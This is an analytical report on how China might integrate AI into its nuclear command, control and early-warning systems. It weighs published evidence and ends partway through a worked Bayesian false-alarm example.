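# AI in China's nuclear forces: the risks of integration and the difficulties of making it work

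## How does China control its nuclear weapons, and where could AI enter?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, links, command posts and procedures that a country's leaders use to learn of an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear strike. China began building its NC3 in the 1960s for a small force of land-based missiles meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It is now extending that system to a much larger force, with submarines, bombers and satellites that detect missile launches. Meanwhile, China's leader, Xi Jinping, has told the military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to adopt artificial intelligence faster, which the PLA calls "intelligentisation". Few public documents show where these two efforts overlap.

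### The weapons

China has about 620 nuclear warheads and probably the fastest-growing arsenal of the nine nuclear-armed states, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. The United States has around 3,700 warheads and Russia around 4,300, according to Federation figures cited in a Breaking Defense news article, *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The article covers the Pentagon's December 2025 annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, which put China's stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024. The Pentagon noted that production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

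Both totals depend on how many warheads are assumed to be in China's newly built silos. Kristensen and colleagues could reach a figure above 600 from the launchers they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to these silos, many of which may be empty. US projections have also been wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted only a little over 200.

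The PLA Rocket Force operates China's land-based missiles, which make up most of the country's nuclear force. It has about 475 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the continental United States. Since 2020 China has been building 320 silos in three northern desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is building another 30 in the mountains for an older liquid-fuelled missile. Other ICBMs travel on trucks, as does the DF-26, which has a range of about 4,000 kilometres and can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The Rocket Force has about 300 DF-26 launchers, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for them. The navy has six missile submarines with 12 launch tubes each. The air force has a small nuclear role, with perhaps 20 H-6N bombers that each carry one ballistic missile.

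China stores nearly all of its warheads separately from its missiles, in a central depot under the Qinling mountains and in regional stores. Special units would have to bring the warheads out and attach them. US officials have told Kristensen and colleagues privately that submarines on patrol carry nuclear warheads, but nobody has confirmed this. Separate storage is a strong safeguard against accidents, including software errors, because a missile without its warhead cannot start a nuclear war by mistake. It protects much less in a crisis, when the warheads would already be on their way to the launchers.

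### Who may give the order

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances, a policy known as no first use. But Chinese officials have said in private that a conventional attack on the country's nuclear force might release it from the promise, and the Pentagon believes Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's rule. Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the government has departed from the policy.

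The Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA and is chaired by Xi, has authority over China's nuclear weapons. It placed the missile force under its direct command through regulations issued in 1967 and has kept it there, while the other services mostly answer to regional commands. Whose consent a launch requires is less clear. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019), a profile based largely on textbooks and histories by Chinese officers, concluded that the top leaders of both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest political body, must authorise any alert or use. *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (Kania, 2019), a study of new technology in Chinese NC3, judged that in all likelihood only Xi could authorise a nuclear attack, as head of both the party and the CMC. The two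 readings are compatible if Xi decides and his colleagues assent, but no public Chinese law specifies whose consent is needed. In its report to the April 2026 review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, China mentioned only the CMC's orders.

Specialists divide the control of nuclear weapons into two tasks. Negative control means making sure that no weapon goes off without a valid order, and positive control means making sure that the weapons do go off when the order comes. Cunningham found that whenever the two pulled apart, Chinese leaders chose negative control, even where this left the force easier to destroy. They went on storing warheads separately after China had probably acquired technical locks for them, and she saw no evidence that they had given commanders advance permission to fire if the leadership were killed. (The locks themselves are an inference. Chinese weapon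 scientists asked for American help with them in the 1990s and did not get it, and Kania found no definitive evidence that China uses them.)

China's leaders have been so unwilling to delegate to their own generals that they seem unlikely to delegate to AI. But every decision goes to a handful of people in Beijing, which creates a bottleneck, so anything that gives them a clearer picture sooner, including AI, will look attractive.

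### What counts as AI

In this debate, "AI" covers three different kinds of software. Rule-based automation follows instructions a programmer wrote in advance, such as sounding an alarm if a heat signal passes a set brightness. Machine learning derives its rules from examples, such as thousands of sensor recordings that people have labelled "missile" or "not a missile", so its reliability depends on how closely a new case resembles those examples. Large language models are machine-learning systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. They can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans, but they can also produce fluent text that is false.

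The Chinese missile force has used rule-based automation for decades. Cunningham traced it to a decision after 1973 to develop an automated command system. In a 1985 test launch, the force used a Chinese-character microcomputer to pass on a commander's spoken instructions, and by about 1998 all of its units had an automated command network. "Command automation" in a Chinese text may therefore well mean computers and data links without machine learning.

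### The path of a warning

China's early-warning satellites give it its first chance to detect a missile launched from a submarine or a silo in North America. The satellites, called Tongxun Jishu Shiyan (TJS) and Huoyan-1, orbit at the speed of the Earth's rotation, so their infrared sensors can watch the same region continuously for the heat of a rocket's exhaust. The Pentagon believes that China launched two more in 2024 and early 2025, for a likely total of five. Large ground radars then track the missile once it climbs above their horizon. In 2019, Cunningham listed three of these radars, in Heilongjiang in the north-east, Fujian in the south-east and Xinjiang in the north-west, and thought that working satellites were still about ten years off, but they arrived sooner. China also has an older network that detects nuclear explosions on its territory through seismic waves, radiation and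 other traces. Because this network can confirm an attack only after a warhead has exploded, it suits a country that plans to absorb a strike before retaliating. At the detection stage, a machine-learning program could distinguish the flare of a missile from a forest fire, a glint of sunlight or an ordinary space launch.

Software must next combine the signals into one picture, a step called data fusion. It matches a satellite's hot spot to a radar's track to determine whether they show the same object. Kania describes a set of satellite and radar warning systems that China Electronics Technology Corporation, a state-owned firm, exhibited at an air show in Zhuhai in 2018. The firm advertised "multi-source fusion" and real-time sharing of intelligence in support of "strategic counterattacks", but Kania found little technical information to support these claims. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese,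 Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, suggests that AI would help the Rocket Force sift vast amounts of data rapidly and pass on timely analysis. Citing *Chinese Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, a 2024 report from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, she writes that joint regional command posts would collect and analyse the data. Those posts also run conventional operations, so a single AI tool for sorting sensor data could serve both nuclear and conventional operations.

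Somebody must then judge how many missiles there are, where they will land, and whether this is an attack at all. Predicting impact points is mostly physics, and rule-based programs do it well. Machine learning might also guess the type of missile, or check the tracks against other intelligence, such as unusual movements at an enemy's bases. Every detector has to trade missed attacks against false alarms, and Kania found that Chinese strategists worry mainly about missed attacks. The Chinese military seems to be less concerned about false alarms than the American or Russian militaries, and to have less historical experience of them. An AI system tuned to avoid missed attacks would raise the alarm more readily.

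The assessment then has to reach the leaders in a form they can use. According to Cunningham, the automated command system already gives distant commanders live video and audio, along with intelligence, maps and weather data. A decision-support system, which is software that sorts data or proposes options while a person decides, could rank the explanations for a warning or lay out the available responses. A language model could write the briefing. The leaders would still make the decision, but these tools would shape what they know when they make it.

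Full automation would matter most for the launch order itself. The Soviet Union explored a fully automatic retaliation system, known as "Dead Hand". According to Kania, Perimetr, the system it is thought to have deployed, kept a person in the loop. In 2024, China and the United States jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

An order probably goes from the CMC's joint operations centre in Beijing to Rocket Force headquarters, then to one of six missile bases, and then through brigade and battalion to the launch company. The automated network can also skip levels, so headquarters can reach a launch company directly if the enemy has destroyed the base in between. The force has radio, cable, fibre-optic and satellite links, and if all of them fail, an officer can carry the order by hand. AI might reroute messages around jamming or spot an intruder on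 the network. Machine learning is poorly suited to authentication, the check that an order is genuine, because a code either matches or does not, and a system that is right 99 per cent of the time would be worse than a simple check for a match. How China authenticates its orders is not public.

Crews at the end of the chain of command prepare and launch the missiles. The usual account has six stages. The first four raise readiness from everyday duty to an alert that allows designated base commanders to launch once they receive a formal order. A preparatory order then sets the exact timing, and a formal order authorises the launch. (Cunningham describes three tiers of alert; the six-stage account subdivides the process and includes the orders.) At this level, AI could help to guide missiles, choose aim points and predict which parts need repair.

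This system works poorly for submarines. An officer cannot deliver an order by hand to a submerged boat, and a crew cannot easily collect its warheads from a mountain depot during a crisis. For these reasons, the navy cannot copy the Rocket Force's practices, as Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar whose work Cunningham cites, has pointed out. Cunningham thinks the problem may lead Chinese leaders to consider giving advance permission to fire, which they have so far avoided on land.

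### Launch on warning

All of these steps would have to run much faster if China adopted launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. The Pentagon calls the Chinese version "early warning counterstrike". In its December 2025 report, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, the Pentagon wrote that China "probably made progress" towards this capability in 2024 and would likely keep training for it through the decade. Part of its evidence is a December 2024 test in which the PLA fired several ICBMs in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require. The Pentagon also believes China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos with solid-fuelled missiles, which need no fuelling before launch.

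The same report is the source of the two most often cited figures on Chinese early warning. According to the Washington Times (2025) and the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, the satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of its launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The Heritage Foundation's summary says the satellites "reportedly" do this, so the Pentagon seems to be passing on a claim from elsewhere rather than its own measurement. It is unclear whether the three to four minutes run from launch or from detection. If they run from detection, the alert could arrive as late as five and a half minutes after launch.

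The time available to respond also depends on how long an incoming missile takes to arrive. Based on the equations of orbital motion, a warhead on the lowest-energy path takes about 32 minutes to travel 10,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from the missile fields of the northern United States to those of northern China. From a submarine in the western Pacific, a plausible distance is 3,000 kilometres, which takes about 15 minutes. For illustration, the last column below assumes that China needs five minutes to send an order, authenticate it and launch its missiles.

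| Attack | Flight time | Alert reaches command centre | Time left after the alert | Time left for checking and deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM, 10,000 km | 32 min | 3 to 5.5 min | 26.5 to 29 min | 21.5 to 24 min |
| Submarine missile, 3,000 km | 15 min | 3 to 5.5 min | 9.5 to 12 min | 4.5 to 7 min |

The time in the last column has to cover radar confirmation, data fusion, assessment, finding the leaders, briefing them and the decision itself. If AI cut two minutes from the technical steps, it would barely matter in an ICBM attack, but against the submarine missile it would save between 30 and 45 per cent of all the time the leaders have. A flatter trajectory would shorten the flight further. The case for using AI to save time is therefore strongest when people have the least time to check its output.

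Analysts disagree about whether China intends to work to this timetable. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading of missiles into the three silo fields in images from several satellite companies, though they say it may have happened unobserved. They describe a November 2021 exercise in which a launch battalion, told that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes, fired on the spot instead of withdrawing. That looks like practice for launch on warning, but outsiders do not know whether the battalion had a nuclear role. They think the silos, satellites and drills could just as well give China the option to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis, without any rule that it must fire on warning. China has less need for such a rule than its silos suggest, because its mobile launchers hide in tunnels across vast mountain ranges and no attacker could expect to destroy them all.

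Chinese writers also disagree about whether launch on warning is compatible with no first use. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, treated a rapid counterattack as compatible because the enemy would already have launched. Other Chinese strategists dispute that, and some think the policy unwise because it leaves little margin for a false alarm. In a white paper of November 2025, the government listed "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities it is building. Five months later, in its treaty report, it promised a counterstrike "in the event that the country suffers a nuclear attack", which, read literally, means after the warheads land. The government did not commit to launch on warning or rule it out in either document.

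### Where the information comes from

China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, and Saalman notes that its official papers on the nuclear force offer principles more than operational detail. Outsiders therefore rely on other sources. Commercial satellite images show silos, garages and tunnels quite clearly, but not the software running in a command post. Chinese officers' textbooks and military newspapers, which Cunningham and Kania used heavily, explain how the system is meant to work, often years after the fact. Articles in Chinese technical journals and notices from arms suppliers show what engineers are studying and what companies are selling, but don't establish what the Rocket Force has put into service.

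Researchers in this field rely heavily on the Pentagon's yearly report. It seldom shows its evidence, since that could expose its sources, and Kristensen and colleagues warn of a bias towards the worst case. They also warn that analysts who cite one another can turn a single estimate into an apparent consensus. The 90-second figure is a small example, as it appears in many places but comes from one document. The nuclear section of the 2025 edition is shorter than in earlier years. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) attributes this to a format change that focuses the report on new information, so a missing item does not mean that the Pentagon has changed its assessment.

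The record on AI is thinner still. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, says it is increasingly uncertain how far nuclear-armed states are building AI and machine learning into NC3. Chinese insiders may not know much more. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises an essay by Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, who has noted that many top Chinese officials and experts know little about their government's nuclear strategy.

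## Where is AI used in or near Chinese nuclear forces, and what is it meant to achieve?

The PLA is buying and testing AI for many tasks that could feed into a nuclear decision, such as reading satellite images, merging sensor data and forecasting crises. But nobody outside China has shown that machine learning is used in its NC3. Yuan's policy brief *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), which draws heavily on Chinese-language journals, found that public information on the subject is scarce. The most detailed inventory is Saalman's survey for SIPRI, but many of its entries are drones, satellites and software that serve conventional forces.

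### What the evidence can prove

Use is documented when outsiders have observed a system or the PLA has acknowledged using it. A contract shows that a unit paid for a system, but not that the system worked, and a request for bids shows only what the unit wanted. Published research is weaker evidence of use than either, and inference is the weakest. The inference is usually that a missile may carry AI because it has to recognise its target and AI is good at recognising things.

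Most of what outsiders know about contracts comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Its report *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examines nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned arms firms awarded in 2020. Saalman takes most of her contracts from that report. She names the army, navy, air force and Strategic Support Force (which ran military satellites and cyber operations until the PLA dissolved it in 2024) among the buyers, but not the Rocket Force.

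*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on a larger collection, from the same centre, of more than 9,000 requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The team used keywords and a language model to pick out the AI-related requests, then read a large subset by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include data collection and some hardware. Many of the budgets were small and the deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was seeking prototypes. The collection contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons systems, and the team could not tell whether any supplier had delivered something that the PLA adopted. The requests have since gone offline and the team withholds references to them, so other researchers cannot easily check the findings.

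None of the PLA requests they describe concerns nuclear weapons. This is only weak evidence that the Rocket Force isn't buying AI. The PLA publishes such requests partly to reach commercial firms that have never worked for it, and it would be unlikely to advertise for nuclear command software this way.

Saalman is more definite about AI in her survey's summary than in its main text. In the summary, under a heading about AI in nuclear systems, she writes that China "has integrated" various functions into its weapons. The sentence does not mention AI, but the heading strongly implies that the functions involve it. In the main text, she describes the same weapons as systems that could or may use AI, and she cautions that information about AI's exact role is not always available.

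| System | Saalman's summary | Saalman's main text |
|---|---|---|
| DF-26 missile | China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability | AI pattern recognition "would" improve its strikes on moving ships |
| Hypersonic glide vehicles | China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability | As they join the missile force, the chances of China using AI rise |
| H-6N and H-20 bombers | China "has integrated" decision making and situational awareness | They "may have some level of AI inclusion" |
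| CJ-10 cruise missile | China "has produced" it, under the label of autonomy and swarming | It "potentially incorporates AI" |
| Jilin-1 satellite | China "has integrated" simulation and modelling | China equipped it with AI in April 2022 |

The claims in the summary are firmer than those in the main text, except for the one about the satellite. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that AI already guides the DF-26, but Saalman offers no evidence that it does.

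SIPRI (2025) has warned that military AI can influence nuclear escalation even when it is not part of a nuclear weapon system, so this inventory also includes conventional systems. For example, an autonomous vessel that hunts missile submarines might threaten an opponent's second-strike force, meaning the weapons that would survive a first strike and could retaliate.

### Missiles and hypersonic weapons

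The argument for AI in the DF-26 comes from its conventional anti-ship role. On the lowest-energy path, the missile takes about 18 minutes to cover its full range of 4,000 kilometres. In that time, an aircraft carrier steaming at 30 knots moves more than 16 kilometres. The warhead has to find the ship again on the way down and distinguish it from escorts, merchant vessels and decoys, which is the kind of task that pattern recognition does well. A nuclear warhead aimed at an air base doesn't require this capability, because the base doesn't move. But the same missile serves both roles, so software that China developed for hitting ships could end up in units that also have nuclear warheads.

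There is some procurement evidence for AI in missile guidance, though none of it mentions the DF-26. Probasco and colleagues found requests for technology to help missiles distinguish ground targets from background clutter, and for ways to improve torpedo homing.

Hypersonic glide vehicles separate from their rockets and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. China's DF-ZF can carry a conventional or nuclear payload, and China has reportedly deployed it on the DF-17 missile. AI might help a glide vehicle choose a path around missile defences. Chinese engineers have studied how to fly several glide vehicles in autonomous formation, and have worked for over a decade on search methods modelled on bee colonies. Saalman does not connect this published research to a weapon in service.

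In 2022, the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers had developed AI to predict the course of another country's glide vehicle. A ballistic warhead follows an arc that can be calculated from physics, but a glide vehicle can turn, so a program has to estimate its next move from how such vehicles tend to fly. Saalman traces the work to the air force's Early Warning Academy. She lists it under guidance for China's own missiles, but predicting a course is mainly a task for the defender. If the program worked, Chinese leaders could learn sooner whether an incoming weapon was heading for a coastal airfield or for Beijing.

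Saalman found no discussion of AI in connection with the JL-2 and JL-3, the missiles on China's submarines.

### Satellites and radars

The most definite reports of AI near the nuclear force concern satellites that photograph the Earth. According to Saalman, the AI that China added to Jilin-1, a commercial satellite, identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. In machine learning, precision is the share of a program's identifications that are correct. If the reports used the word that way, one identification in 20 was wrong, and the figure does not measure how many objects the program missed.

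Saalman also writes that an AI-powered Chinese satellite tracked the US aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in May 2022, and that details emerged in May 2024 of a radar satellite, Taijing-4 03, capturing images of the American naval base at Norfolk. She believes Taijing-4 03 may be one of a group of five satellites with onboard AI processors that identify targets quickly. Her reference for both events is a news article from April 2022, which predates both, so the citation is probably a mistake and the claims need another source.

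These satellites look for ships and bases, which is useful mainly in a conventional war. They could also help in a nuclear crisis by showing whether American bombers had left their airfields. A separate fleet of satellites would detect a missile launch, and Saalman cites no evidence of machine learning on board them.

The evidence on radar is more relevant to early warning. Saalman reports that the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began working on deep learning for target recognition as early as 2015. The company also worked on compressing the many-layered neural networks used in deep learning so that they could run on smaller processors, and on smart sensors that combine data from several radars. This shows a decade of development, but it doesn't show whether any of the work reached the large radars that track ballistic missiles.

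Procurement records show how much the PLA wants data fusion in general. In 2020, the Strategic Support Force and institutes of China's main space contractor ordered fusion and image-analysis systems for satellites. Probasco and colleagues found three levels of ambition in requests from 2023 and 2024. The simplest requests were for cleaning up a weak signal from one sensor, others were for combining several sensors to locate an object, and the most ambitious were for merging different kinds of data, including images from foreign-owned satellites. The requests cover ships, submarines, ground targets and objects in orbit, but Probasco and colleagues mention none for missile warning.

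"Early warning" can refer to detecting cyber threats as well as missiles. In November 2020, the Strategic Support Force reportedly bought an AI-based "early warning platform" from a firm called EverSec. The platform monitors computer networks for cyber threats, not incoming missiles.

### Command aids and war games

AI could influence a nuclear decision well before any missile warning, through software that leaders use to follow a developing crisis. Probasco and colleagues found requests for decision-support systems that would gather news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. One unit wanted to tabulate the time, place and circumstances of events and forecast where they would lead. Another wanted a system to help commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events".

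None of these tools has a stated nuclear purpose, but the CMC directs both conventional and nuclear forces, and its members would probably want such forecasts in a confrontation over Taiwan. If the software predicted an American attack, they might raise the Rocket Force's readiness before any sensor had detected a launch. This use is an inference, but the PLA has asked for this type of software in writing.

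An older contract supports the same conclusion. The army made a purchase from 4Paradigm, a Chinese AI company, for use in decision-making and modelling. The company advertises a platform that builds machine-learning models automatically. Saalman does not report what the army did with what it bought.

Yuan makes the stronger claim that nuclear command and control systems increasingly rely on deep learning and on expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning. But he names no Chinese example, and he makes the claim just after saying that information on China's nuclear use of AI is scarce. It reads as a description of nuclear command in general, and is not evidence that the Rocket Force has such software.

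Saalman describes AlphaWar, an AI-based war-gaming simulator built by DataExa, a PLA supplier. A team at the PLA's Information Engineering University reportedly runs simulations to assist human decisions and improve the machine's knowledge of combat. Researchers have also connected a military AI system to commercial language models to teach it about unpredictable opponents. Saalman does not indicate that any of these games includes a nuclear exchange. Commanders who train against a simulator will absorb its picture of how an enemy behaves, and that picture could be wrong.

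### The weapons laboratory

Scientists at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear warheads, have published work on generative AI and on neural networks that reconstruct three-dimensional images of particles. They have also used deep learning to simulate the cloud of debris from a very high-speed collision. In 2023, the academy's graduate school held a seminar on AI in materials science. Tsinghua University's Department of Engineering Physics, which collaborates with the academy, hosted a forum in 2025 on using AI across the nuclear disciplines.

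This is solid evidence of research at an institution with a nuclear mission, though most of the topics also have civilian uses. China announced a halt to nuclear testing in 1996, so its weapons designers depend on simulation. Faster simulation would help them maintain old warheads or develop new ones, but it would not directly affect how China interprets a warning or authorises a launch.

Much of what Chinese organisations publish on AI and nuclear technology is about using AI to predict faults, monitor reactors and plan maintenance at civilian power stations. In 2025, for instance, the China National Nuclear Corporation's power company connected its AI platform to a language model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Counting publications about power stations as military work would greatly exaggerate the military's activity.

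### Uncrewed vehicles and the search for submarines

Drones are the part of China's military AI most visible to outsiders. The BZK-005, a long-range reconnaissance drone, has flown patrols over the East China Sea. The September 2025 military parade in Beijing focused on uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade does not show how much these vehicles can do without a remote pilot.

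Saalman includes these vehicles because they could watch, disrupt or attack an opponent's nuclear forces. The CJ-10 cruise missile, which she calls "purportedly" dual-capable, is the only weapon in this part of her inventory that may carry a nuclear warhead.

The strongest nuclear connection is submarine detection. Missile submarines are the most secure part of the American second-strike force because they are hard to find. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for technology that might find them, including programs that recognise a vessel from sonar recordings and a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system" that would use satellite measurements of sea height and temperature. Other requests were for maps of ocean noise, salinity and temperature layers, which affect how far sound travels. China's navy had already awarded an ocean-mapping contract in 2020 to StarTest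 Marine, whose products include a sonar vehicle that could detect submarines in a crisis.

Yuan quotes a 2026 Foreign Affairs article in which Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul claim that China has deployed sensors in the oceans and in space with the eventual goal of tracking US submarines around the globe. Because the claim is their own, it doesn't independently confirm their reading of the requests. In their CSET paper, they link China's interest in submarines to a possible war over Taiwan, where American attack submarines would threaten Chinese ships. Sonar software that can recognise an attack submarine could also be trained to recognise a missile submarine. China is still far from being able to destroy America's missile submarines in a first strike, which would require tracking all those at sea at once.

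### How AI could make these forces safer

According to Yuan, AI could help the PLA process data more efficiently and accurately, understand the battlefield better, make decisions faster and rehearse operations. Some Chinese scholars argue that AI could even make nuclear war less likely.

Saalman summarises a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng for Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy. They argued that more efficient reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed states distrust one another and struggle to guess each other's intentions. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could reduce the risk of misjudgement by making early warning more reliable. All three also thought AI could help check whether states were keeping arms-control agreements.

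One argument for using AI in early warning is that it could reduce false alarms by comparing data from different sensors. Suppose a satellite and a radar each misread one harmless event in 1,000 as a missile. If their errors are unrelated, both will misread the same event only once in a million. Software can compare their readings in seconds and add other evidence, such as whether enemy bombers are still on the ground. A leader who sees one alarming signal and ten reassuring ones has good reason to wait. China may particularly need this help because its military appears to have little experience with false alarms.

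The benefit of comparing satellite and radar signals depends on their errors being unrelated. If one program cleans up both signals before comparing them, a flaw in that program can corrupt both. Yuan lists this risk, an AI system becoming a single point of failure, among the factors that could influence nuclear use. A careful designer would keep the two channels separate for as long as possible and show leaders where the signals conflict.

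AI might also give leaders more time, which they would need most in a submarine attack. They could use the extra minutes to check the warning. But the Rocket Force could instead treat faster processing as a reason to plan for a faster launch, which would leave leaders no better off. The software's effect on safety therefore depends on China's launch policy.

A more durable way to gain time is to make the force so hard to destroy that nobody needs to decide within minutes whether to retaliate. If Chinese leaders are sure that enough missiles will survive, they can wait for a warhead to explode before they retaliate, as their traditional policy assumed. AI could plan unpredictable routes for mobile launchers, or warn their crews when a foreign satellite is about to pass overhead. Chen and Zhu suggested using strategic deception and adversarial networks, which can generate images that fool an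 enemy's recognition software. They also pointed to non-digital answers to AI, such as building silos that can withstand a heavier strike.

Communications matter as much as the missiles, because leaders who fear losing contact with their forces have a reason to give orders early. Probasco and colleagues found requests for algorithms to counter jamming and for cyber defences that mislead and trace intruders. They also found requests for facial recognition at military bases and for software that detects gambling or other behaviour that could expose a person to blackmail, possibly among the PLA's own personnel. There is no public evidence that the Rocket Force uses such tools at nuclear sites, but if it did, they could strengthen negative control by making theft or unauthorised use of weapons harder.

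This case is stronger because it does not require a machine to decide anything. The argument about survivability is its most convincing part, because using AI to hide launchers offers a large benefit at little risk of accidental war. If the AI hides a launcher badly, China may lose the launcher. Using AI for warning is more dangerous, because a misread warning could lead China to retaliate against an attack that never happened and so start a war by accident.

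One weakness of the case is that the Chinese authors, as Saalman presents them, argue from what AI could do in principle and offer no test results. They also see risks. Yuan cites Zhang's concern, in a 2022 article, that AI will shorten decision time and produce faulty assessments from poor or biased data. Chen and Zhu worried that better reconnaissance would help the United States find mobile launchers. They thought that even without finding all of them, the United States could cast doubt on China's ability to retaliate, which would put pressure on Chinese leaders to strike first.

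Yuan reports that Chinese experts are, on balance, fairly confident that nuclear deterrence will remain stable, because they think that current uses of AI are tentative and that nuclear-armed states will keep protecting their weapons by hardening, hiding and duplicating them.

### Would China's leaders let a machine launch?

An autocrat has little reason to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because his power depends on keeping such decisions to himself. The reluctance of China's leaders to delegate even to their own generals fits this argument. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts have relatively little trust in AI for nuclear command and insist on human intervention.

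The one serious argument for an automatic launch system is that, if Xi and his colleagues feared a surprise attack would kill them before they could give an order, it could discourage the attack by guaranteeing retaliation. The usual alternative is to let generals fire if the leadership is dead, but a leader who fears a coup might prefer a machine to generals with political ambitions. He would then have to trust that the machine could never mistake an earthquake, a cyberattack or a communications failure for the destruction of Beijing. China also needs such a system less than a country with a few vulnerable bases would, because it has mobile missiles.

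There is no public evidence that China has built or ordered an automatic retaliation system. Saalman's inventory lists none, and Probasco and colleagues describe no request for one, although such a project would be among the last to appear in public records. According to Yuan, Chinese experts broadly agree that no nuclear-armed state has shown a clear intention to apply AI or autonomous systems to its nuclear weapons. They expect AI to affect the surrounding systems, from early warning to missile defence. The closest reference in the Chinese literature is Zhang's remark that AI could improve "autonomous nuclear delivery platforms". Such a platform might steer itself after a human order without making the decision to launch.

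The argument about autocrats is much weaker for the stages before the launch order. A leader who distrusts his officers will want to keep the launch decision for himself, but for the same reason he may prefer a computer's assessment to theirs. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may value decision-support systems partly because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement. Xi could therefore keep sole authority over a launch while relying heavily on software to assess whether China was under attack.

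For now, storing warheads separately from missiles is also a physical barrier to automatic retaliation, because a computer cannot attach a warhead to a missile. That barrier would disappear at any silo where China kept a missile armed and ready to fire.

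## How could an AI early-warning system mistake peace for attack?

A leader who keeps the launch decision to himself still needs a warning system to tell him whether missiles are coming. That system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. Machine learning may reduce both kinds of error, but it can also introduce mistakes that older software does not make, some of which an enemy or a third party could cause on purpose. China has published no error rates for its warning satellites and radars, so the best guides to how such a system might fail are simple arithmetic, the American and Soviet record, and the concerns of Chinese analysts.

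### From a heat signal to an alarm

The basic steps are easiest to see in the American warning satellites of the Cold War. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) uses physics and public records to reconstruct how they worked. Each satellite spins once every ten seconds and sweeps a line of about 6,000 infrared sensors across the Earth. Each sensor measures the infrared light from a patch roughly a kilometre square. Onboard software filters out the slowly changing background and sends any remaining signal above a fixed threshold to the ground. The system then compares each bright patch with the readings from ten seconds earlier and later. A missile usually moves to another patch between readings, while most natural flashes barely move.

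In choosing a wavelength, the designers also accepted a later warning in return for fewer false alarms. Water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb sunlight in two narrow infrared bands where rocket exhaust is very bright, so a sensor tuned to those bands picks up less reflected sunlight. But the same gases also block the exhaust's light until the rocket has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, which delays detection by about a minute.

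A machine-learning classifier would replace the fixed rules with a score for how closely each new signal's brightness, flicker and movement resembled those of the launches in its training data. Designers still have to decide what score triggers an alarm. If the threshold is high, the system may miss a dim or unusual launch, and if it is low, more sunlit clouds and gas flares will set off the alarm. With a better classifier, the scores of launches and clouds overlap less, so the designers can reduce both errors at once. But as long as the scores overlap, lowering the threshold to catch more attacks will produce more false alarms.

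American warning sensors were sensitive by design, and people filtered the results. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, described balancing sensitivity against false alarms as a continuing problem. From January 1979 to June 1980, command posts held 147 conferences to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America, or about one every four days. Officers escalated only four events in 1979 and 1980 to the next level of conference, and never called the highest one, which would have brought in the president.

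China would have to do the same filtering, probably with a low threshold, given its strategists' fear of missed attacks.

### What an alarm is worth

If a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and seldom gives a false alarm, it is natural to assume that an alarm almost certainly means an attack. This is wrong when attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

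Here P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". For illustration, suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, that the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that on a peaceful day it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm. These numbers are invented and do not describe any real system. An alarm can come from an attack or from an error, so the calculation is:

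(0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

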